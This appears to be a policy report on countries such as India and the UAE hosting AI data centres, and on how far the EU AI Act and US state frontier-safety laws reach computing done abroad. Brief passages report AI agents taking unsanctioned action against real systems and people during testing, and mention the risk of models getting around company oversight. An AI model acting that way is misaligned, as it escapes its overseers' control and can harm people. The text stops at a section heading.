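# Middle-income countries as AI hosting hubs and their effect on global AI safety norms

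## What is an AI hosting hub, and which safety commitments might it weaken?

An AI hosting hub is a country that seeks to house AI data centres serving customers beyond its borders, whoever owns the models that run there. India, Brazil, Vietnam, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) compete for this business. Many of the companies they court are American, and these companies work under American law, follow European law when they sell into the European Union, and have made public promises about safety. It is unclear how far those laws and promises still apply when the data centres are in Mumbai or Abu Dhabi.

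Some American AI models already run on computers in India and the UAE. On 12 November 2026 OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, announced that businesses could run its GPT-6 Luna model inside India. Business Standard's *OpenAI to process AI requests in India to meet data localisation needs* (2026) reports that requests are now handled and answers computed in the country because some Indian customers, particularly financial firms, need their data to stay there. Amazon's cloud division had offered two earlier OpenAI models on similar terms since August, from sites including Mumbai and Hyderabad, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India* (2026). Microsoft (2025) reported that it was using American chips in the UAE to serve models from OpenAI and from Anthropic, another leading American developer.

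Serving Indian customers from machines in India is a limited form of hosting. A full hub also sells computing to customers abroad, and the five countries compete for that business.

### Training, inference and frontier models

AI companies use data centres both for training, the computing that builds a model, and for inference, the computing that runs the finished model to answer users. The Indian service that Anthropic launched in October 2026 is an example of inference. The Free Press Journal's *Claude Gets A Local Home In India* reports that a customer's prompt and the reply from Claude, Anthropic's model, both pass through servers in India.

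Training a model produces a very large file of numbers, called its weights, and anyone with a copy of that file and enough chips can run the model. The operator has to load the weights onto the machines at any site that does inference. A country that hosts only inference therefore still houses the weights, which are what a thief would most want. Some of these models are major ones. OpenAI (2026) announced in February that it would take 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity from Tata Consultancy Services, with room to grow to 1 gigawatt, so that its most advanced models could run in India.

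Developers also use models internally, without releasing them to the public, for instance to write code or to test a new system before customers see it. A law that starts to apply when a company sells a model in some market does not cover internal use. The company could do the work in any country with enough chips.

Much of the effort to prevent severe harm from AI focuses on frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The companies that made safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit defined frontier AI as models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. California instead set a threshold of more than 10^26 computing operations used in training. Under the Seoul definition, a dangerous model can stop counting as frontier simply because rivals have become more capable. California's fixed threshold covers more developers as computing gets cheaper,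 but it misses models that reach the same capabilities with fewer operations.

### Five countries and their income classes

The World Bank sorts economies into classes by gross national income per person, which is roughly the average amount a resident earns in a year. Middle-income countries are those in the two middle classes. The Bank revises the list every 1 July, and the current one uses 2025 incomes and applies until the end of June 2027. The thresholds below come from Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026).

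| Income class | Income per person, 2025 | Hosting countries in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $1,175 or less | none of the five |
| Lower-middle | $1,176 to $4,635 | India |
| Upper-middle | $4,636 to $14,375 | Vietnam, Brazil, Malaysia |
| High | more than $14,375 | UAE |

Vietnam only recently became an upper-middle-income country. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026) attributes the change to exports, which grew by more than 15% in both 2024 and 2025. Some lists still show Vietnam as lower-middle income, including *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (2026), a table from ACPE, an American accreditor of pharmacy schools. The table is correct for the other four countries.

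Middle-income countries vary widely in income per person. India's is $2,760, according to the Free Press Journal, and would have to rise by about two-thirds to reach the upper-middle-income group. Malaysia's is $12,380 after growing 6.5% in a year, according to The Star's *The long climb to high income* (2026). At that rate, it would pass the current high-income threshold in about three years, though the threshold moves with inflation.

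Income matters because the worry about hosting hubs often rests on an unstated assumption that a poorer government gains more from a data centre and has less money to supervise it. The UAE is a useful check on that assumption because it is rich but competes for the same investment and customers. Leaving it out would also exclude one of the largest projects. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi as the largest such deployment outside the United States.

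The term "middle power" overlaps with "middle income" but does not mean the same thing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a jurisdiction that has no frontier developer of its own but influences how others' models are used, through its market, its regional standing or its rules. To identify frontier developers, the paper applies California's threshold of 10^26 operations to published estimates of training compute as of 30 July 2026. France and Canada are rich but count as middle powers because the models of Mistral AI and Cohere fall below the threshold. China is an upper-middle-income country but not a middle power, because it has frontier developers.

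### The commitments at stake

The first layer of safety commitments is promises by companies. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and two from Abu Dhabi, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. A safety framework states which model capabilities are dangerous and what safeguards they trigger.

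AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which outlines what a framework contains. For example, a company that fears a model could help a novice make a biological weapon has to say in advance how much help would be intolerable, explain how it chose that threshold, and define it precisely enough for people to tell whether a model has crossed it. The company tests the model before release and, as appropriate, before and during training, and monitors how close it is getting to the threshold. It also plans safeguards, including strong security for unreleased weights. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

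The location of the computing bears on these elements very unequally.

| Element of a framework | What the company promises | Does the site of the computing matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | To fix the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable | Hardly; the threshold describes the model |
| Evaluations | To test for dangerous capabilities and take account of outside testers' results | Somewhat; outside testers may need the host's consent or local access |
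| Protection of weights | To apply robust security controls to unreleased weights | A great deal; buildings, staff and local law differ from site to site |
| Promise to halt | To stop if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold | Not in principle |

The commitments do not exempt computing done abroad. Where they provide for a government to advise on thresholds or receive information too sensitive to publish, the role goes to the company's "home government", defined as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. OpenAI's home government is therefore the US government, even if its servers are in Mumbai.

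The weakness of these promises is that they are voluntary and the company itself judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It may change its approach later, as long as it publishes the change and the reasons, and it may withhold commercially sensitive details. A company that finds its own framework inconvenient can therefore rewrite it at home instead of moving anything to Abu Dhabi.

The second layer is binding law. The two main examples are the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53). Geography could matter a good deal here, depending on how far each law binds conduct outside the jurisdiction that enacted it.

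The third layer is international. Governments have signed declarations and set up bodies to test models and compare methods. At Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to a declaration on AI, published by the Australian government as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). None of the five hosting countries was among them. The same leaders backed cooperation on the science of AI safety in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government. At the close of the summit, the UK government announced that a larger group of 27 nations had agreed to work out shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI help with biological and chemical weapons. Several countries' testing bodies now cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation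 and Science. None of this can stop a company from doing anything, but the common definitions and tests are valuable because governments could later build binding rules on them.

### The worry as its proponents put it

Regulatory arbitrage happens when a company moves an activity, or restructures it on paper, so that a stricter rule no longer applies. A race to the bottom happens when governments loosen their rules in turn to win or keep business. Either can happen without the other, since a company may exploit a gap that no government opened on purpose, and a government may loosen its rules without attracting any companies.

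Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, made an early comparison of AI with offshore finance and with flags of convenience, the practice of registering ships in countries such as Panama and Liberia to avoid safety, tax and labour rules. Nussbaum argues that if shipowners can do this with large ships that anyone can track, software will be harder still to hold to any country's rules. In the essay's hypothetical example, a firm wants to flood a neighbouring country's election with misinformation. A holding company in Bermuda runs an algorithm licensed from Ireland in a rented data centre in Brazil, and sends the profits to Guernsey.

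The comparison has force, but it is weaker than it first appears. The firm in the sketch is a small operator misusing a model, whereas the Seoul promises came from large companies. Nussbaum concedes that such companies, which had a lot to lose, owned the most effective systems at the time, and expected trouble once smaller and less careful organisations had them too. The shipping analogy also assumes that location determines which law applies, which is the point most in dispute. A ship's registration largely settles whose safety rules apply on board. Servers have no equivalent registration, and an AI law may apply because of where the computing happens, where the developer has its headquarters or where people use the model. Moving the computing achieves much only in the first case.

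Another worry is that hosting hubs could weaken US control over computing power, even if no one uses them to escape regulation. Before the big Gulf deals of 2025, the AI-policy publication Transformer interviewed researchers who thought that countries hosting a lot of computing power would gain influence over safety rules and over who may use the chips. Konstantin Pilz, then at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington policy group, argued that the more computing power sits outside the United States, the less say the US government has over whether people use it responsibly.

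Hosting could also strengthen safety commitments, since a hub may add rules of its own or import stricter ones. The best-known way of importing them is the Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU as firms or governments adopt them as their own standard. US export controls can have a similar result, because the government licences needed to ship controlled AI chips to a given buyer or country often carry security conditions. Microsoft obtained licences under the Biden administration for chips equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 processors, and in September 2025 for the equivalent of 60,400 more. It says it had to meet strict cybersecurity and national-security terms to get them. It also signed an agreement with G42, the UAE's state-backed AI company, in which both undertake to meet or exceed US standards on physical security, customer checks and responsible AI. This is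 Microsoft's own account, so it shows what the parties agreed to but very little about how well they comply.

### Five channels

Hosting abroad could weaken safety commitments in five ways, which differ in who acts and in what traces they would leave.

Most people have relocation in mind, in which a developer moves training or internal use to a hub because a safety rule doesn't apply there. If this were happening, large training runs would shift abroad soon after a strict rule took effect, and would go to places with light AI rules even where power and chips were no cheaper. Building abroad is weak evidence by itself, because a company may build in Abu Dhabi when it cannot get electricity at home. Transformer attributed the Gulf deals largely to a shortage of electricity, citing a projection that AI data centres worldwide would need 130 gigawatts more by 2030 while total American generation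 grew by only 30. That comparison overstates the American gap because it sets worldwide demand against one country's supply. The "burdensome regulations" in the same article were rules about power plants and the environment. The Indian cases fit the theory even less well, since OpenAI and Anthropic brought inference to India partly so that customers could comply with Indian data requirements.

A company might get much of the benefit of relocating just by threatening to do it. If it tells legislators that it will build elsewhere, they may soften the bill. The evidence would then be in lobbying records and amendments, which would show companies naming rival host countries shortly before a rule was weakened. Investment figures would show nothing unusual. This effect is hard to test because a successful threat produces no relocation to count, and legislators drop provisions for many reasons.

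Uncovered developers are companies based in a hub that have signed no commitments and that no frontier law covers. They could train models on computing installed to serve foreign customers. The sign of this would be a model at or near the frontier from such a company, with no published safety framework. So far this looks like a future concern. On the estimates that Schwab and colleagues used, even Mistral AI and Cohere fall short of California's threshold, so a newcomer in a hub probably has some way to go. But local law would do little to restrain a company that reached it. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models.

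The fourth channel is the dilution of norms through diplomacy. A government that relies on income from data centres may press for softer wording in international talks, and the computing on its soil gives it more weight there. If this is happening, one would expect successive declarations to become vaguer about severe risks, with host governments on record as asking for the change. Both are needed as evidence, because governments with frontier developers of their own may also want softer wording.

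Hosting model weights abroad can put them at risk even when the developer and the host act in good faith. Weights in a foreign data centre may be easier to steal, a government could seize the site, and an enemy could attack it. Signs of these risks would be intrusions at overseas sites, official demands for access, physical damage, or developers keeping their newest weights at home. Yusuf Mahmood, a researcher at RAND, told Transformer to expect weights to be "significantly harder" to secure abroad, and Pilz thought theft by China would be a lot easier there, partly because American intelligence agencies see less. These are informed judgements, made before the later Gulf deals set security conditions. The risk of attack has since become concrete. In September 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that the Emirates were replacing the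 single ten-square-mile campus near Abu Dhabi with a network of smaller, hardened sites after Iran named the campus as a target. Spreading out the sites makes it harder to destroy everything in one strike, but it also increases the number of places where somebody has to guard a copy of the weights.

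## Do frontier safety rules still apply when the computing moves abroad?

Frontier safety rules mostly still apply, because hardly any of them depend on where the computers are. The EU AI Act applies mainly according to the market where a developer sells, and California's law applies to the developer. The New York and Illinois laws do mention place, but so broadly that almost any model on sale worldwide will qualify.

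### The EU AI Act

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers providers that place a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located" in the EU or outside it. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and releases it under its own name. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time. The clause applies wherever the computers are, so a company that trains a model in Abu Dhabi and sells it in Germany has the same duties as one that trains in Bavaria.

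Another clause covers foreign companies that provide or use an AI system "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Its purpose, according to Recital 22 in the Act's explanatory preamble, is to prevent circumvention. The recital gives the example of an EU company that sends data to a contractor abroad. The contractor runs a high-risk AI system on the data and returns only the results, so the system never enters the EU. This matters for India, whose outsourcing companies do this kind of work for European clients. If one of them uses AI to screen job applications for a German employer, the system falls under the Act even if every computer involved is in Hyderabad. The recital is slightly narrower than the article because it refers to output intended for use in the Union. A provider that had no idea its output would be used in Europe could therefore argue that the Act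 does not apply to it.

The output clause does less for frontier safety than it seems to, because it applies to AI systems, while the Act's duties on severe risk apply to providers of general-purpose models. The Act treats a system such as ChatGPT separately from the model inside it, and providers take on those duties only once they place a model on the market.

The strictest of those duties depend on how much computing was used to train the model. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate smaller models, as *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out. Under Article 55, the provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its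 physical infrastructure. The duty to secure infrastructure is the only part of the Act that directly affects foreign buildings, because a model's infrastructure can include a rented data hall in Abu Dhabi.

The European Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 regulation amending the EU AI Act, changed other parts of Article 2 but not the clauses on foreign providers.

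### The American state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to frontier developers and defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

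Large developers have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, but the section on penalties covers only large developers, so a smaller one that ignores the law faces no fine under it.

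SB 53 doesn't specify whether its duties apply to models outside California, and California courts presume that a state law does not govern conduct wholly outside the state unless the legislature made that clear. This presumption hardly matters for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have their headquarters in San Francisco, because the law regulates writing, publishing and reporting, and they do those things from California wherever their chips are. The presumption would probably exempt a company in Bengaluru that does no business in California.

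Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition of an amendment, which became law in March 2026 and brought the act closely into line with California's law (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *The new frontier*). Unlike California's law, the amended act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State" (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Deploying means making a model available to a third party, so one New York customer is enough for the act to apply. But a model that a company trains in Abu Dhabi and uses only among its staff in San Francisco appears to fall outside it. Of all the rules discussed here, this is the clearest case in which moving the computing could change whether a rule applies.

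In July 2026 Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law, and the first to require an independent audit every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses New York's territorial wording only where it requires large developers to register with the state. Its sections on frameworks, audits and incidents have no territorial limit, as in California's law.

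| | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule attaches to | The EU market; for AI systems, also use of the output in the EU | The developer | The developer, if the model is at least partly in the state | The developer; registration only if the model is at least partly in the state |
| Training threshold | 10^25 (presumption of systemic risk) | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
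| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | Varies with severity | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
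| Start | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

The three states also require disclosure within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law firm Wiley's client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the start date for New York, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the phasing in Illinois. The EU fine applies to providers of general-purpose models. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites a higher maximum of 7% or €35 million for practices that the Act prohibits outright.

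None of these laws puts frontier duties on the company that runs the data centre. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) distinguishes firms that only host or license other companies' models from the developers that New York regulates. The law firm Freshfields notes that the EU has importer and distributor roles for AI systems but not for general-purpose models. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have put obligations on computing providers too, according to CSIS. Without it, a data-centre operator in Abu Dhabi or Mumbai owes safety duties to its customer by contract and to its own government, but not to California.

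### Federal law in December 2026

Congress could displace the state laws, and SB 53 expressly yields to any federal law that preempts it. As of early December 2026, Congress appears not to have enacted a frontier safety statute. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported in September that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills.

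The most detailed draft is the Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released for discussion in June. *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) compares it with the state laws. The bill copies most of their duties, including those on internal use, and adds an audit every six months by a licensed outside auditor. It would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, which would affect the California, New York and Illinois laws most.

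Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill in September but had not published its text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

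A federal duty on developers would still apply to an American lab that moved its computing abroad, just as SB 53 does, and Congress could settle the doubt about its territorial reach by including a clause on it. A federal law that overrode state rules and put little in their place would be worse for safety than any move to a hosting hub. If it replaced them only with a power to block releases, no American rule would cover the internal use of unreleased models.

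The US executive branch can already restrict access to AI models regardless of where the servers are. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the federal government issued an export-control directive blocking access by non-US citizens to Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. The directive applied based on users' citizenship. Export controls also cover shipments of AI chips, where location does matter.

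### Four cases

Suppose an American lab, large enough to meet every threshold, trains a model in Abu Dhabi and releases it worldwide. The EU AI Act does not apply during training, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Once the lab releases the model in the EU, it must document how it trained the model and meet the Act's duties on systemic risk. California law imposes the same duties on the lab whether it trains the model in Abu Dhabi or Oregon.

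A lab might try to avoid frontier safety rules by having an Emirati subsidiary do the training. California's SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue, so the subsidiary would still be a large developer, though Californian officials might find it hard to sue. They would do better to argue that the parent company "initiated" the training, which seems a strong argument if the parent designed the model, ordered the run and sells the result. Using a subsidiary makes no difference in the EU, where the duties fall on whoever places the model on the market.

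If the lab keeps the model for internal use, the European duties on models no longer apply. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Recital 97 adds that the duties should not apply to a developer's own model in purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect the rights of people in the EU. The position is in some doubt if the lab's staff in Dublin use the model. White & Case's *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope, part 2* (2024) treats supplying a system or a model for one's own use in the EU as enough to bring a provider under the Act, but the Act's definition of "putting into service" covers only systems. The lab would probably have any duties that apply to the system, but none of the duties on systemic risk.

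California's law is much stronger here. The lab's framework has to cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and the lab has to review its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Only the transparency report is not required, because that duty applies when a lab releases a model.

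It is harder to tell which laws cover an Emirati developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. Free supply can count as placing a model on the market, so the EU Act probably applies if the developer offers the weights to Europeans. The Act's exemptions for open-source releases do not lift the duties on models with systemic risk. The developer would also need a representative established in the EU. It would meet California's definition if training took more than 10^26 operations, but a developer with no business in the state could dispute both whether the law applies and whether the court has jurisdiction. New York and Illinois define a "person" by a list of private entities that ends with any other "nongovernmental" organisation. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which publishes the open-weight Falcon models, is a government research body and could argue that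 it is not a person under either law. The EU definition of a provider, by contrast, expressly includes public authorities.

The last case is an Indian developer that serves only Indians. EU law would not apply, because the developer places nothing on the EU market and the output stays in India. Read literally, SB 53 would apply to anyone in the world who trained a large enough model, but a California court is unlikely to read it that way, so only Indian law would apply.

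| Case | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| US lab trains in Abu Dhabi and releases worldwide | Applies in full from release in the EU | Applies in full |
| The same lab keeps the model for internal use | Duties on models do not apply | Applies, apart from the transparency report |
| Emirati developer releases open weights | Probably applies, with weak means of enforcement | Fits the wording above 10^26 operations; doubtful in practice |
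| Indian developer serves only Indians | Does not apply | Fits the wording above 10^26 operations; almost certainly does not apply |

In the two cases with an American lab, replacing Abu Dhabi with Texas would change nothing in the table. In the other two, the outcome depends on where the developer does business. A company that wants to avoid the EU Act has to stay out of the EU market, which it can do without moving any servers. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, for example, withholds the rights to them from people and companies based in the EU. Yew and colleagues list this kind of distancing among the ways to comply with the letter of the Act while defeating its purpose, but they note that there is so far little evidence that companies are doing such things in response to the Act.

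### Where the rules run out

The largest gap is internal use, where the EU's duties on systemic risk do not apply, whether the computing is in Paris or Abu Dhabi. There is already evidence of the danger. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 two frontier developers and the UK's AI Security Institute published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during testing. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

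California fills part of this gap for developers within its jurisdiction, but the protection is weak because developers write their own assessments, the state receives a summary, and the public has no right to see it. Moving the model abroad does little to worsen the problem, except under New York's scope clause.

The rules are also hard to enforce against developers with no presence in a regulated market, because a fine only works against a company that has assets or customers to lose. The Commission can order a recall, which would seriously threaten a company selling access from its own servers but would do almost nothing about weights that people have already downloaded. For now, few developers are in this position, and most of them fall below the thresholds. The Technology Innovation Institute has also signed the Seoul commitments, so it has at least made promises that do not depend on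 American or European jurisdiction.

The most direct gap for a hosting hub is inspection. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services documents but no power to enter a site or test a model. The Illinois auditor will have a right to see unredacted materials, though the developer may insist that this happen on the developer's premises, and the bill gives the auditor no right to visit a data centre. The Commission can ask for information and for access to a model, but it cannot send inspectors into a building in Abu Dhabi without the UAE's consent. Regulators will depend on the lab to notice and report security lapses by its contractor there, such as a door left unlocked.

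A lab that finds intruders have copied its newest model weights from an overseas site may not have to tell California, New York or Illinois. California's SB 53 counts unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and the New York and Illinois texts use the same words. The lab would therefore have no duty to report the theft to any of the three states until someone was hurt. The federal draft would remove the requirement of actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. In the EU, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which commits them to report serious security breaches, including the theft of weights, within five days.

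Whistleblowers might make up for some of this, and California's SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger. But it protects only the developer's own staff who work on such risks, so it doesn't cover a guard or technician employed by the data centre's local operator.

### Do EU rules travel with the model?

The four cases show when a company has to follow EU rules, but a company may also follow them where it doesn't have to. When an American lab sells the same model in Munich and Mumbai, the Indian customers have no rights under the EU Act, but they benefit if the lab applies the same measures everywhere. This is the company-led form of the Brussels effect. In the government-led form, other countries copy the legislation. Siegmann and Anderljung thought in 2022 that both forms were likely for AI, according to AI World's *Notable AI Research Papers*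 (2026).

Joel Christoph doubts that the company-led form will happen by itself. As Schwab and colleagues relate it, the argument rests on a comparison with the EU's data-protection law. To comply with that law, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data, and it then made no sense to run weaker ones elsewhere. Compliance with the AI Act is easier to divide by market. A company can offer the same model everywhere but give European customers the full risk assessments and everyone else the legal minimum. Running two tiers costs little because the company has already paid for the expensive part, the model. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, describes a compliance team preparing its first safety report under the EU code. The team can write a report for Europe alone or one that regulators elsewhere could also accept.

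The opposing argument, which Schwab and colleagues attribute to Iradukunda (2025), is that the safety measures in the EU code apply to the model itself rather than to the products built around it. Customising a frontier model for each market would be expensive, so the code becomes the worldwide baseline for companies that sign it.

The two sides agree that a company will not want to build two models. Christoph also allows an exception for frontier models, where reducing risk may require changes to the model itself. On this account, the EU can shape those changes only if it specifies them early enough. The two sides still disagree about how much of the code requires changing the model and how much can be met without doing so.

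The code's examples of safety measures include some that change the model's weights and some that operate around the model. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data and training a model to refuse certain requests both change the weights, so their effects go wherever the model goes, including a server in Mumbai. Filters that check prompts and answers run alongside the model, and a company can set them differently in each region. It can also vary by region whether access is limited to vetted users. Iradukunda's "throughout" is therefore too strong. Christoph's account of a fixed model with variable paperwork leaves out these filters and access limits, which a company could weaken for one country without retraining anything.

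Security is harder to divide by location than either side's argument implies, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights. A lab that guards its servers well in Frankfurt but badly in Mumbai has not protected the model. Article 55 requires adequate protection for the model itself and makes no exception for copies that serve customers outside Europe. The EU's security rule should therefore apply in a hosting hub by law as well as by habit, but only for models also sold in Europe, and the inspection problems described above would remain.

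The evidence for government-led spread is mixed. CSIS finds that American state laws and international rules have converged on safety frameworks, public disclosure, risk assessment and risk reduction. But the voluntary Seoul commitments had asked for much the same before any of these laws existed, so the convergence can't be due to the EU alone. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, treats the EU Act as one approach among several and argues that regimes learn from one another, which fits this evidence better. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would go further and let developers comply with part of the state's rules by agreeing to be bound by the EU code's safety requirements.

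Companies seem comfortable with rules this light. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared state framework as the basis for a de facto national standard. This is some evidence that labs are not looking for somewhere to escape the framework, though supporting a light rule requires little change from them and may prevent a stricter one.

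Anyone with accounts on a model's European and Indian services could test part of the dispute between Christoph and Iradukunda by sending the same dangerous requests to each service and comparing the refusals. Since the weights are the same, any difference would have to come from the filters or settings around the model.

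## What draws AI companies to these countries, and do looser safety rules play a part?

AI companies build where they can power their chips soonest, which matters more to them than taxes or the price of electricity. Customers also influence the choice, especially where a client or a law requires data to stay in the country. Looser safety rules seem to play a small part at most. Few rules are burdensome enough to justify a delay, and most frontier safety rules would still apply because they depend on who develops the model or where it is sold. Copyright law is different because it can depend on where a company trains its model, and OpenAI's most explicit warning about training elsewhere concerned copyright.

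### Investment and capacity in the five countries

Governments and news outlets count different things when they report data-centre investment. The Press Information Bureau's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026), an Indian government briefing, puts the country's cloud data-centre capacity at about 1,280 megawatts, with nearly $70 billion of investment under way and another $90 billion announced. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Real Asset Insight's *UNCTAD* (2026) reports that UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, placed Brazil, India and Malaysia among the ten largest recipients of data-centre investment in 2025. The UAE figures come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, which profiles a single site in Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI is a research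 organisation that tracks large data centres through satellite images and company disclosures.

| Country | Operating | Under construction | Announced | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | About 1,280 MW, cloud data centres of all kinds | Nearly $70bn | A further $90bn | February 2026, Press Information Bureau |
| Malaysia | — | — | Nearly $100bn since 2021, at whatever stage | November 2026, CNA |
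| Brazil | — | — | Top-ten host of foreign investment in 2025 | January 2026, Real Asset Insight |
| Vietnam | — | — | — | — |
| UAE (Stargate UAE only) | 0 MW | 200 MW, $7.6bn, due December 2026 | 1,000 MW in all, $37.9bn, by early 2028 | 18 November 2026, Epoch AI |

A dash means the figure is missing, not zero. For scale, a typical nuclear power plant produces about 1,000 megawatts.

These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the five countries, because India's megawatts include ordinary cloud computing and the UAE row leaves out every other site in the country, including those that Microsoft uses. Whether a sum includes the chips also makes a large difference. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, cites Bank of America research that chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of the upfront cost of a current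 data centre. A project priced with its chips can therefore look five times as big as the same project priced without them.

### Why announcements run ahead of construction

UNCTAD counted more than $270 billion of data-centre investment in 2025, over a fifth of the world's greenfield investment (foreign companies' spending on new facilities). UNCTAD's *International investment trends* explains that greenfield figures include estimates of future capital spending and do not measure the money that moved that year. The full cost of a campus that will take five years to build can therefore be counted in a single year's total.

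One project can also dominate a country's figure. France came first in 2025 with $69 billion, and $43 billion of that was for one campus planned by MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. The United States received $29 billion. Yet according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, it hosted around 75% of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025, and the whole EU hosted less than 5%. The ranking differs so much from installed computing capacity partly because it counts only foreign money. Andaman Partners' *Global FDI rebounded in 2025 but the recovery is narrow* (2026) points out that China is missing from the top ten although it is one of the largest builders of data centres. The ranking will also understate India to the extent that Indian companies such as Tata pay for their own data centres.

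Many announced projects start late, and some may never start. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that up to half of the projects due worldwide in 2026 could be delayed. Up to 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction in February, although a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. Developers also file speculative or duplicate requests for grid connections. Industry insiders told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that two-thirds of data-centre power requests are dropped once developers have to pay to keep their place in the queue.

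The 5,000-megawatt campus that the governments announced in Abu Dhabi shows the gap between announced and operating capacity. On 18 November, Epoch AI counted no capacity in service at Stargate UAE, the OpenAI part of the campus. It expects 200 megawatts there in December 2026 and 1,000 in early 2028. The December date is uncertain because Epoch AI inferred it from a satellite image taken a year earlier, and a similar building in Ajman, another emirate, fell more than a year behind. The reported plan to replace the campus with smaller, hardened sites makes the later phases even less certain.

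### Who owns the chips, and what they are for

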